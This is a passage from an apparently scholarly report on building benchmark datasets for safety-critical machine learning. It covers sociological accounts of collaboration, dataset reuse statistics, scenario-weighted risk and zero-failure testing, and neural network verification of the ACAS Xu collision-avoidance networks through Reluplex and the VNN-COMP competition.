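The groups in these programmes were rivals, but they shared an aim. Two well-known accounts from the social study of science describe groups that cooperate without a shared aim. Neither is about benchmarks, so applying them to datasets is an inference.

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" in a 1989 article about a zoology museum at Berkeley in the early twentieth century. A boundary object is flexible enough for different groups to use in their own ways, but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. The museum's director wanted specimens for his research on evolution and the environment, amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's nature, and trappers wanted to be paid. They could all work with the same specimens and field notes without agreeing on what these were for. This took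 deliberate effort, because the director had to give collectors precise instructions for preserving and labelling what they caught.

If a benchmark dataset works like this, safety engineers and machine learning researchers could both use it for decades without changing their aims or methods. The only people who work together might be those who set the labelling rules.

In his 1997 book *Image and Logic*, Peter Galison puts more weight on contact between groups. He studied how theorists, experimenters and instrument builders in physics worked together despite having different standards and vocabularies. He compared them to peoples who trade without sharing a language. Traders agree on how to exchange particular goods, even if they disagree about what the goods mean, and over time they develop a simplified common language, or pidgin. With enough contact, the pidgin can grow into a full language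 that a new generation learns as its first. Galison called the places where such exchanges happen "trading zones".

In Galison's account, a dataset would matter mainly because it gets engineers and researchers to meet. If they argue over the same test results each year, they might agree on what terms such as "operational domain" mean, and some might eventually form a new speciality. People who download the files but never meet would have no chance to develop a common language.

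The two accounts therefore lead to different advice. Someone who follows Star and Griesemer would spend the money on clear labels and instructions so that each group could use the data independently. Someone who follows Galison would spend more of it on workshops. For them, TREC, whose participants met regularly and helped shape the next dataset, would be a better model than a dataset that is only posted online for download.

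### What happens after publication

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied how machine learning researchers used datasets from 2015 to 2020 and whether research was concentrating on a few of them. They examined 26,691 papers that used 2,063 datasets across 133 tasks. The data came from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to datasets and to tasks such as face recognition.

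They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times researchers working on a task used dataset i, n is the number of datasets, and x̄ is the average number of uses. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and approaches 1 if they all use the same one. Koch and colleagues also applied a correction for small samples. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, close to the 0.63 for incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank figures they cite. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker in language processing.

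The study also measured how often researchers borrowed datasets built for a different task. In more than half of the task communities, researchers used borrowed datasets at least 57.8 percent of the time. In computer vision the figure was 71.9 percent, while half of the language processing communities borrowed less than 27.4 percent of the time. Most communities had created more datasets than they had borrowed, but they used their own less. Only 7.49 percent of image generation papers tested their methods on datasets made for that task. Across the field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

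These findings suggest that a new safety dataset won't attract users simply by existing. It would have to compete with established datasets, on which a good score already earns recognition. But the study covers only machine learning, so it can't show how often machine learning researchers and safety engineers adopt each other's datasets.

A researcher can also borrow a dataset without contacting the people who built it or understanding what the data mean, so borrowing doesn't amount to collaboration. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of German bank records from 1994 that researchers use to test programs for predicting credit risk. The dataset's documentation mixed up or misdescribed the values of eight variables, including the borrower's type of housing. Groemping traced the original papers and published a corrected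 version in 2019, but the faulty one has still been widely used. Someone who only wants to compare algorithms may hardly notice such an error, but a bank deciding on loans would have to.

The field a dataset comes from may gain nothing from its use as a benchmark. Raji and colleagues quote the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who wrote that "legions" of researchers had tried to build the best classifier for two popular datasets, one of iris flowers and one of mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

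Koch and colleagues distinguish between importing a dataset unchanged and adapting it to a new task, for example by adding labels. Adapting a dataset is more promising for collaboration, because safety engineers and the builders of a street dataset could work together to add severity ratings to its existing images.

### Claims of generality

Raji and colleagues object to the way researchers interpret popular benchmarks. They argue that the common task framework arose for practical, narrowly defined tasks such as speech recognition and machine translation, and researchers later stretched it to cover vague abilities such as "visual understanding". A finite dataset can't represent such an ability. Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a set of English-language tests whose makers chose the tasks partly from an informal survey of colleagues.

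They describe this as a failure of construct validity, meaning the test doesn't measure what people claim it does. ImageNet's builders, for instance, said it had the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world, but 45 percent of the images in a 2011 version came from the United States and about 1 percent from China. A single average score makes the problem worse. Wagstaff points out that 80 percent accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99 percent or more.

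Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks but limit them to concrete tasks in a stated context. For broader questions, they would use other methods, such as audits and close study of errors. The datasets that the National Academies committee wants, with scenarios and severity ratings, are much closer to this kind of benchmark than ImageNet is.

Kutz and colleagues, who propose a common task framework for science and engineering, don't cite this criticism, but parts of their design answer it. They restrict the framework to systems that change over time according to physical or biological laws, and they give each method twelve scores instead of one. Two are for forecasting from clean data, four for coping with noise, four for learning from limited data, and two for handling a system whose parameters have changed. The basic score is

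score = 100 × (1 − ‖prediction − truth‖ / ‖truth‖)

where the double bars measure the overall size of a set of numbers. A perfect prediction scores 100, a guess of all zeros scores 0, and anything worse is negative. For long-range forecasts of chaotic systems, where no method could match every value, the formula compares statistical patterns instead.

*Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) presents a first version with two systems of equations, and its results show why separate scores help. On one system, reservoir computing averaged 99.9 for short forecasts from clean data, while an LSTM, another type of neural network, averaged 99.3. For long-range forecasts from moderately noisy data, reservoir computing averaged −33 and the LSTM 51, although both results varied widely between runs. An engineer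 with noisy sensors who saw both scores would choose differently from one who saw only the first.

This addresses the problem of the single average, but only partly addresses the claim to generality. The permanent collection consists of six standard textbook systems. Kutz and colleagues themselves call these toy models, and success on them wouldn't show that a method is ready for an aircraft. They also plan a changing collection of real data from fields such as robotics and smart buildings, which comes closer to what Raji and colleagues ask for. When Wyder and colleagues wrote in October 2025, the independent test hadn't yet happened because their public competition had no launch date.

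Kutz and colleagues want the experts behind each real dataset to write a one-page summary, so that people can take part without knowing the field. This should bring in more entrants, but not necessarily more joint work. They accept that the framework measures how well a method predicts, not whether its mathematics is sound, and they suspect that physical scientists have been slow to adopt it because their work starts from established laws. Safety engineers may hesitate for a similar reason, since a safety case depends on an argument and leaderboards don't score arguments.

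### Three tests of success

NIST's goals for TREC, as NIST's *About TREC* lists them, were to encourage research on large collections, to increase communication among industry, universities and government, and to speed the transfer of research into commercial products. Similar distinctions are useful for judging whether a dataset has helped safety engineers and machine learning researchers:

- **Shared use:** both communities use the same dataset, whether or not they work together.
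- **Joint work:** members of both communities build, analyse or publish something together.
- **Adoption in practice:** results obtained on the dataset enter a standard, a certification process or a deployed system.

The tests for shared use and joint work need different evidence. Published results from both communities can establish shared use, but download counts can't because they don't show which community the users belong to. The evidence for joint work is the names and backgrounds of the people who built a dataset or wrote a paper about it. A machine learning team that consults a safety standard has used safety engineers' work without working with any of them.

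A result has been adopted in practice only if someone outside research relies on it. In its contribution to a book on TREC, IBM says that taking part helped improve its products and services. This is some evidence of adoption, but it comes from a participant and doesn't identify a particular result. A clause in a standard or a regulator's approval would be stronger evidence.

A dataset can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a yearly competition for neural network verification tools could produce plenty of joint work without affecting any certified product. A regulator could also adopt test scenarios that machine learning researchers never use.

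## What a dataset for safety-critical machine learning has to contain

The National Academies committee wants each benchmark dataset to include scenarios, severity ratings, and a range of probability distributions over the scenarios, since nobody knows exactly how often each scenario will occur in use. A component would pass only if its risk stayed below the tolerance under every distribution in that range.

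An ordinary benchmark has one mix of test examples and usually one average score. The committee explains elsewhere in its report that learning algorithms keep their average error low partly by making more mistakes in rare cases. That is sensible when the goal is a good leaderboard score, but mistakes in rare cases may be the ones that kill people when the algorithm is used in a car.

### Risk across scenarios

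As a formula, the committee's measure of risk is

R(p) = Σₛ p(s) e(s) h(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of scenario s, e(s) is the component's error rate in s, and h(s) is the harm an error would cause in s. The component passes if R(p) is at or below the tolerance for every distribution p that the builders allow.

Take a hypothetical pedestrian detector with three scenarios, a tolerance of 0.02 and harm on an arbitrary scale from 1 to 10.

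| Scenario | Error rate | Harm | Share in mix 1 | Risk in mix 1 | Share in mix 2 | Risk in mix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road by day | 0.001 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.0009 | 0.60 | 0.0006 |
| Busy crossing | 0.01 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.0045 | 0.30 | 0.0150 |
| Person stepping out from behind a parked car at night | 0.05 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.10 | 0.0500 |
| **Total risk** | | | | **0.0104** | | **0.0656** |
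| **Accuracy** | | | | **99.77%** | | **99.14%** |

The detector passes under the first mix and fails under the second, where the dangerous scenarios are more common. Its accuracy drops by only 0.63 percentage points, but its risk rises more than sixfold.

Suppose the developers have time for one improvement. If they remove every error on the open road, accuracy in the first mix rises from 99.77 to 99.86 percent, but risk in the second mix falls only from 0.0656 to 0.0650. If they instead cut the error rate for the person behind the parked car from 0.05 to 0.0044, accuracy in the first mix rises only to 99.82 percent, but risk in the second mix falls to 0.02 and the detector passes. A leaderboard based on accuracy in the first mix would rank the version that fails above the one that passes.

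R(p) is a weighted average of the products e(s)h(s), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the builders allowed every possible mix, the detector would have to keep the product at or below 0.02 in each scenario, which means error rates of at most 0.02, 0.004 and 0.002. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, derive a similar rule for error rates alone: a detector that meets a limit in every condition also meets it under every mix of those conditions.

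Their rule holds only if each recording belongs to exactly one condition. Weather satisfies this, but distance doesn't, because a single frame can show both near and far cars. The data within each condition must also resemble the data the detector will receive in use, which is harder to check. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) gives the example of a model with a 1 percent error rate that works perfectly for 99 percent of people and fails for everyone else. A "busy crossing" scenario could hide the same problem for wheelchair users, and the builders would discover it only if they had made wheelchair users a separate scenario.

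The severity ratings need more detail than the committee's specification suggests. The formula gives every error in a scenario the same harm, but SMIRK's engineers treated missing a pedestrian and braking unnecessarily as separate hazards. A dataset for such a system would need a harm value for each kind of error in each scenario. Some driving and rail datasets already include safety annotations, but a numerical severity rating is a stronger commitment than a label such as "critical". The rating multiplies an error rate, so doubling it doubles that scenario's contribution to the risk.

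The committee warns that a single model built to cope with a wide range of distributions may be so conservative that it performs poorly. It suggests models that adapt as conditions change, for example by switching between versions trained for different conditions. The switching mechanism can also fail, so the dataset would also need recordings of the moments when conditions change.

### Records, labels and scores

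The committee wants datasets for five kinds of component but doesn't say what an entry in each would look like. The table below is an inference from the committee's account of how engineers would collect and test the data.

| Component | A data record | Its label | A score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised component | A camera image or other sensor reading, with its scenario | The position and type of each object | Error rate in each scenario, weighted by harm |
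| Novelty detector | An input that may or may not resemble the training data | Familiar or novel | Share of novel inputs missed at an acceptable false-alarm rate |
| Operational-domain detector | Position, light, weather and road type at one moment | Inside or outside the domain | Share of departures missed at an acceptable false-alarm rate |
| Reinforcement learning controller | A sequence of situations, actions and results | The reward or harm that followed | Frequency and severity of harm when the controller runs in a simulator |
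| User model | A recording of a person using the system, with the system's true state | What the person seems to believe about the system | Share of dangerous misunderstandings that the model detects |

Novel inputs are hard to collect because engineers usually train on the ones they have, which makes them no longer novel. The National Academies committee suggests that designers list the ways inputs might vary, such as the height, colour and speed of other vehicles, and create examples that vary in those ways. They would keep some examples out of training and use them for testing. By training with increasing numbers of known novelties, they could see how quickly the error rate falls and estimate its eventual level.

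This estimate is valid only if the known novelties are typical of future ones, and the committee says nobody can check that before deployment. Researchers could also train on any public novel examples, so a referee would have to keep the test examples secret.

The committee wants engineers to train an operational-domain detector by "surrounding" the domain with examples of every way a system could leave it. For SMIRK, these would include dusk, rain and a second pedestrian. But dusk might be well inside the domain of another company's car, so a shared dataset can't use a fixed label of "inside" or "outside". It would have to record the conditions so that each user could apply their own definition of the domain.

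Engineers often collect data for a controller in two rounds. People first operate the machine by hand to produce good examples, and early versions of the controller then add more varied ones. The labels for a user model are annotators' guesses, so a high score would show only that the model agrees with the annotators, who may have misread the user.

The committee also wants every component to report a measure of its uncertainty. If a component assigns a probability of 0.99 to a pedestrian going to one of three places, pedestrians should go to one of those places in 99 percent of such cases. Engineers need fairly little data to adjust these probabilities, but the data have to match real use as closely as possible. A dataset would therefore need a separate portion for this adjustment, which most image benchmarks lack.

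### How much a clean test result can prove

A component that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If its true rate is α, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − α)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. Setting this probability to 5 percent and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α) ≈ 3/α

If a system has zero failures in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

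A perfect result on 50,000 images supports a claimed error rate no lower than about 6 in 100,000. Supporting a claim of one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. A camera running at ten frames a second would take nine and a half years to record that many images. If the target is a rate per flight hour, as it is in aviation, the test would take more than 340,000 years of flying.

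Goldman and Tsotsos list the failure rates that the International Electrotechnical Commission allows at its four safety integrity levels. For parts in continuous operation, the limits run from 10⁻⁵ failures per hour at the lowest level to 10⁻⁸ at the highest. For parts that act only occasionally, they run from one failure in 10 uses to one in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that a part meets the strictest limit would take about 30,000 failure-free uses if it acts occasionally, or 300 million failure-free hours if it runs continuously. A large dataset could provide that many uses but not that many hours, so its builders have to decide early whether a trial is an image, an encounter or an hour.

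The trials in the dataset also have to be independent. Patel and Jung tested detectors that find cars in lidar data, each made of four neural networks. The detector rejects a detection when its networks' outputs differ too much or their confidence that a car is there is too low. Patel and Jung set the cut-off so that, on average, no more than 1 in 100 of the accepted detections in a frame would be wrong. They calculated that choosing such a cut-off requires at least 299 error-free units of data, and that a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995.

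Patel and Jung used validation data from KITTI and nuScenes, two public driving datasets with thousands of frames each. If every frame counts as a unit, both have enough data for the 1-in-100 limit. But consecutive labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same place. If each continuous recording counts as one unit, nuScenes has only 150 units and KITTI has 45. They ran 240 tests of whether a cut-off chosen in one condition still worked in another. They got a definite answer in 168 tests when they counted frames but in only 5 when they counted recordings, and those 5 were all for a much looser limit of 1 in 10. For a safety dataset, thousands of short drives would be more useful than a few long ones with the same number of images.

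Each scenario also needs its own trials. Suppose the builders of the three-scenario dataset record 50,000 independent images in the proportions of the first mix. Only 500 will show a person stepping out from behind a parked car at night. Even if the model makes no errors on those 500, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.006, three times the rate this scenario requires if the builders allow every mix. About 1,500 such images would be enough, so the builders should record dangerous scenarios more often than they occur. Making claims about many scenarios at once requires more confidence in each. With 100 scenarios, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 7.6, so each scenario needs only about 2.5 times as many images.

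A component can also pass with some failures if the test is large enough. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector that may miss at most 0.2 percent of signs. A detector with exactly that miss rate would miss about 200 signs in a test of 100,000 images. To show with 99.99 percent confidence that its true miss rate is no higher than 0.2 percent, the detector has to miss fewer than 149.

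These calculations all assume that the test data are a random sample of what the component will meet. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image datasets are almost never random samples, because their builders choose some categories and fill each with whatever pictures they can get. If convenient pictures are also easier to recognise, the score will be too high, and adding more pictures of the same kind won't correct it. In their example, the correlation between how images are chosen and the model's accuracy is only 0.1. A dataset containing half of all possible images would then estimate accuracy no better than a random sample of 100.

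Their conclusion that test sets have little statistical foundation depends on how large this correlation is, which they concede nobody knows. They also allow exceptions. For example, all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital if its X-rays don't change much from year to year. A complete log from a fleet of cars would be closer to a random sample than pictures from the web, which is another reason the operators' recordings matter.

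### Redundancy and the rejection of uncertain inputs

Engineers can answer the three billion trials by pointing out that no single component has to be that reliable. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that, contrary to popular belief, a sensing algorithm doesn't need to have almost no failures on a dataset before a car can use it. Automated cars have several kinds of sensors, and a sensing failure matters only if it could lead to an accident.

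*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) finds that independent subsystems greatly reduce the test data needed. If two independent channels each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes when either reports one, their miss rates multiply. To reach one miss in a billion, each channel may miss about one pedestrian in 32,000. About 95,000 failure-free trials per channel would support that rate. With three channels, each may miss one in 1,000, and about 3,000 such trials per channel would be enough. But the channels' false alarm rates roughly add, so ghost braking becomes more common.

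The rarity of danger also reduces the number of test examples needed. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) separates how often obstacles appear from how often perception misses them. If a car met a dangerous obstacle every thousand miles and failed to see one in a thousand of them, it would have one failure per million miles. The paper gives the reported injury rate in the United States as less than one per million vehicle miles. Researchers could support the one-in-a-thousand miss rate with about 3,000 independent encounters, but they would need separate driving data for the obstacle rate.

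The savings from redundancy largely disappear if the channels fail together. Suppose heavy rain affects two channels, so that the second misses 1 percent of the pedestrians the first misses. The combined miss rate is then about one in 3.2 million, more than 300 times the target. Testing independence directly would take about 95,000 cases in which the first channel had failed, and collecting those would take about three billion trials. Engineers therefore have to use the design to argue that the channels are independent, for example by showing that their sensors work on different physical principles.

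*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers instead of by the number of sensors. Two cameras give little protection against fog. Two different kinds of sensor can also fail together if their networks were trained on the same dataset and it left out skateboarders. A shared dataset could therefore make sensor failures less independent. It could also help engineers find common failures, provided it includes simultaneous recordings from all the sensors, because camera images alone can't show whether the radar would have missed the same person.

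A system can also reject inputs that look unfamiliar or uncertain, as SMIRK does. Goldman and Tsotsos object that a car on a motorway can't switch off its perception when the images are unfamiliar, and that the component that rejects inputs needs its own test. A classifier and a novelty detector can also fail together if they rely on the same features. A network learns only the features it needs for its task, so an unfamiliar object may produce features similar to those of a familiar one. The classifier then gives a wrong answer and the detector raises no alarm.

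Rejection can discard many correct detections even when it works. When Patel and Jung moved a cut-off from one condition to another and it still met the 1-in-100 limit, the detector kept at most 29 percent of its correct detections, so it met the limit largely by ignoring real cars. They recommend a second target for missed objects, and a benchmark that scores rejection would need one too.

### Benchmark scores as evidence of safety

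Even with scenarios and severity ratings, R(p) is still a score for one component, and the National Academies committee has a reservation about such scores. It writes in Research Gap 10 that general performance metrics are "not generally sufficient for evaluating safety", and it calls for metrics and guardrails tied to particular variables, scenarios and tasks. One reason it gives is that engineers often can't tell whether a good or bad result comes from the model's design, its training or some peculiarity of the data. Another is that a system may not detect when it has left its operational domain, and its score doesn't apply outside that domain.

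This isn't a contradiction of Research Gap 2, because a risk score with scenarios is much more specific than accuracy.

Patel and Jung's results show how a general metric can miss a specific problem. Researchers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, which is 0.5 if the measure separates right from wrong answers no better than chance and 1 if it does so perfectly. One measure's AUROC was slightly higher in rain (0.856) than in clear weather (0.844). But with a cut-off chosen in clear weather, the average share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9 to 17 percent in rain. Wrong detections were more common in the rain, and AUROC by definition doesn't depend on how common they are. The rain data came from only 24 recordings, in places with different traffic, so rain itself may not have made wrong detections more common, but AUROC would not reflect such an increase whatever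 its cause.

The evidence is mixed on whether a gain on one dataset carries over to another. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation in machine learning, and some of its findings are reassuring. Reusing popular test sets for up to a decade had caused little or no overfitting on ImageNet, the Netflix Prize and more than 100 other competitions. Methods that improved results on ImageNet also tended to improve them on CIFAR-10, another set of everyday images.

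Gains carried over less well to more distant tasks. Pretraining on ImageNet helped models read chest X-rays, but the models with the best ImageNet scores were not generally the best at X-rays. In another case, models seemed good at finding collapsed lungs because most of the positive images showed a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20 percent on the cases a hospital would want to find, patients who don't have a drain yet.

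Liao and colleagues also sampled 103 papers that reported benchmark results and found that more than 65 percent used three datasets or fewer. Results on so few datasets give readers little basis for judging how well an improvement will carry over to other data. The multiple datasets the committee requested would help, especially if several covered the same task in different places.

The reassuring finding about reused test sets may not extend to certification. It comes mostly from classification research, where many teams compete for a better ranking. A company that needs to pass a fixed test has a stronger reason than those teams to tune its product to the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) assumes that developers have done this. As one remedy, it considers making them declare their system's settings in advance, but someone would then have to decide what happens if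 the system fails.

*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), the New Lines Institute report that proposed the $1.5 billion programme, claims that benchmark scores keep rising without matching gains in real-world reliability. Its evidence is mostly about language models, so it offers little support for the same claim about pedestrian detectors. But its distinction between accuracy and consistency is more widely useful, because a benchmark that tests each input once can't reveal whether a system gives different answers to the same input.

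### Choosing test data by known kinds of defect

A representative test set may contain very few of the cases in which a component fails. Software testers have long dealt with this by looking for inputs that trigger known kinds of defect, such as division by zero. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adapts this idea to machine learning.

Engineers using their method first choose a measure of data quality and identify the kind of defect it can reveal. They then apply the measure to the test set and add data if the set falls short. They check that the component does worse on the new data, because data it handles easily hasn't exposed a defect. A successful addition therefore lowers the score, whereas a researcher competing on a leaderboard wants to raise it. The engineers can then repeat the process with another measure.

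Sahu and Carlan tested a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33 percent of them in a standard German dataset, which had no label for snow. After they added artificial snow to the images, it missed 32.6 percent. They also tested a network that marks railway track in pictures taken from trains and trams. Its score for overlap with the correct area fell from 57.68 to 43.87 percent when they added artificial fog.

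Sahu and Carlan checked how many pairs of labels in the railway dataset, such as "human" and "rail track", appeared together in at least one image, and found 712 of the 714 possible pairs. This figure did not show that fog was missing, because the weather labels covered only sun, rain and cloud, and a coverage measure can find gaps only among the conditions that someone has listed.

Artificial images can also be too hard. The stop-sign network missed 98.33 percent of signs in images that Sahu and Carlan altered to produce unusual patterns of activity inside the network. Such images might never occur on a road, so Sahu and Carlan advise checking whether deliberately misleading images could occur in the operational domain before using them. They leave open whether synthetic data can replace real recordings.

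*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) calls for test data that are both representative and able to reveal failures. A representative test set may not show how a component fails, and one full of difficult cases doesn't show how often it will fail in use. The committee's formula is one way to get both. The builders can collect as many images of snowy stop signs as they need to measure the error rate in snow, then multiply that rate by the probability of snow. The extra images make the estimate more precise without exaggerating how often it snows.

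This works only for scenarios in the catalogue. The railway dataset didn't include fog, so no weighting could have corrected it, but an experienced train driver would probably have put fog in the catalogue.

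## Collision-avoidance networks and the neural network verification competition

Formal verification covers every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only a sample of the situations a component will meet. Since 2017, researchers who build verification tools have tried them on the same 45 small neural networks, which come from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks are now a standard benchmark in a yearly competition, and engineers in the aviation industry have begun to use some of the competing tools.

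### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. Engineers have been developing a newer system, ACAS X. Its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises the aircraft whether to turn. The engineers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern because certified aircraft computers have limited memory.

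Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and others therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. The table has seven inputs. Five are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and the system's previous advice. The developers picked nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 parameters. The 45 networks together take up less than 3 megabytes.

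Each network scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn is 3.

The smaller networks were harder to certify. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if it had made no errors, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 2 in a million on its error rate, and only if the encounters were a random sample of real ones. A network also accepts every value between the table's entries, so it could match every entry and still give bad advice between them.

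### What it means to prove a property

Two of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues published concern an intruder directly ahead. In words, the network must never advise "clear of conflict". With ρ for the distance, θ for the intruder's direction and y for a score, the constraints have this form:

inputs: ρ₁ ≤ ρ ≤ ρ₂ and −θ₀ ≤ θ ≤ θ₀, with similar limits on the intruder's heading and both speeds

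output: y(clear) > min{y(weak left), y(weak right), y(strong left), y(strong right)}

A verification tool looks for a counterexample, which is an input within the limits for which y(clear) is no higher than any of the other four scores. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on that input and see the wrong advice. If it shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property for all of the infinitely many inputs within the limits. It may also run out of time before doing either.

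The difficulty comes from the hidden units. Each one computes a weighted sum of values from the layer before, then outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is on) or zero if it is negative (the unit is off), a rule called a ReLU. If the on-off pattern were fixed, only linear equations and inequalities would remain, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, could solve them quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

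Reluplex is a program that extends the simplex method to handle ReLUs. It temporarily lets a unit's output differ from what the ReLU would give for its sum, then fixes these mismatches one at a time. For example, a network with two hidden units might compute max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the question might be whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. The first hidden unit must then output 0.5, but its sum is still 0. Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5, then raises x to 0.5 to match. All the values are now consistent, so x = 0.5 is such an input, and Reluplex found it without trying the units' on-off patterns separately.

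If a unit needed repair five times, Reluplex split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. After it had split on about 10 percent of the units, the rest often had only one possible state. On eight simple questions with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all eight, while the best of five existing solvers answered three.

### What Reluplex proved

The times below are totals for all the networks that Reluplex settled, converted from seconds.

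| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar conditions: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, second case: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
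| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in other regions | 1 each | Proved | 50, 28 and 5.5 hours |

The counterexamples needed interpretation. Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The property was too strict. The counterexample to property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

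The proofs also have limits. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The team kept the rounding errors small but acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. And a proof about a single piece of advice doesn't establish that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, a question the team left for future work. Similarly, SMIRK's two collisions happened despite correct detections.

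### From a test case to a yearly competition

Other researchers soon built on Reluplex. *DeepSafe* (2017) used it to check whether small changes to an input could alter a network's answer. The Reluplex team explained in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) how each extra on-off choice multiplies the cases a solver may have to examine. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), on the convolutional networks common in image recognition, still cites the ACAS Xu result as a sign that the method could work on real networks.

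The competition, VNN-COMP, began in 2020 and takes place every summer alongside Computer Aided Verification, a leading conference on formal methods. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists the competition's aims as fair comparison, standard interfaces and bringing together "the neural network verification community", a single community whose members come from several fields.

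VNN-COMP is close to the common task framework. Each question, or "instance", consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks come in a common file format, ONNX, and the properties in another, VNN-LIB. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented computers of equal cost. In 2024 and 2025, entrants had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets.

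Agreeing on a format for properties took years. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the first version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can also express properties that involve several networks. Every benchmark in the main track adopted it within the year.

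A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. In 2026, the tool NeuralSAT settled 963 instances of a benchmark on chatbot safety, but the organisers penalised another 86 of its answers. It finished on −3,270 points, which counted as a score of zero. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled only 823 instances but made no errors, and scored 76. NeuralSAT would have beaten SuperSimple if the leaderboard had counted only correct answers. Safety engineers would also consider a false assurance much worse than no answer, as the scoring does.

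The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If tools give different answers, any tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. They can't check proofs this way. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image network, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the next best tool proved 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT got full marks and the other tool's score fell to 61.5. But the researchers who built the benchmark had removed instances with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty tools. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its result needs confirmation. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

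The competition also lacks an independent referee. Six of the 2026 report's nine authors also worked on competing tools, and the winning team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track. The organisers publish their scoring scripts and all the results, which makes favouritism easier to detect. Still, NIST was more independent when it scored DARPA's speech recognition teams, because it had no entry of its own.

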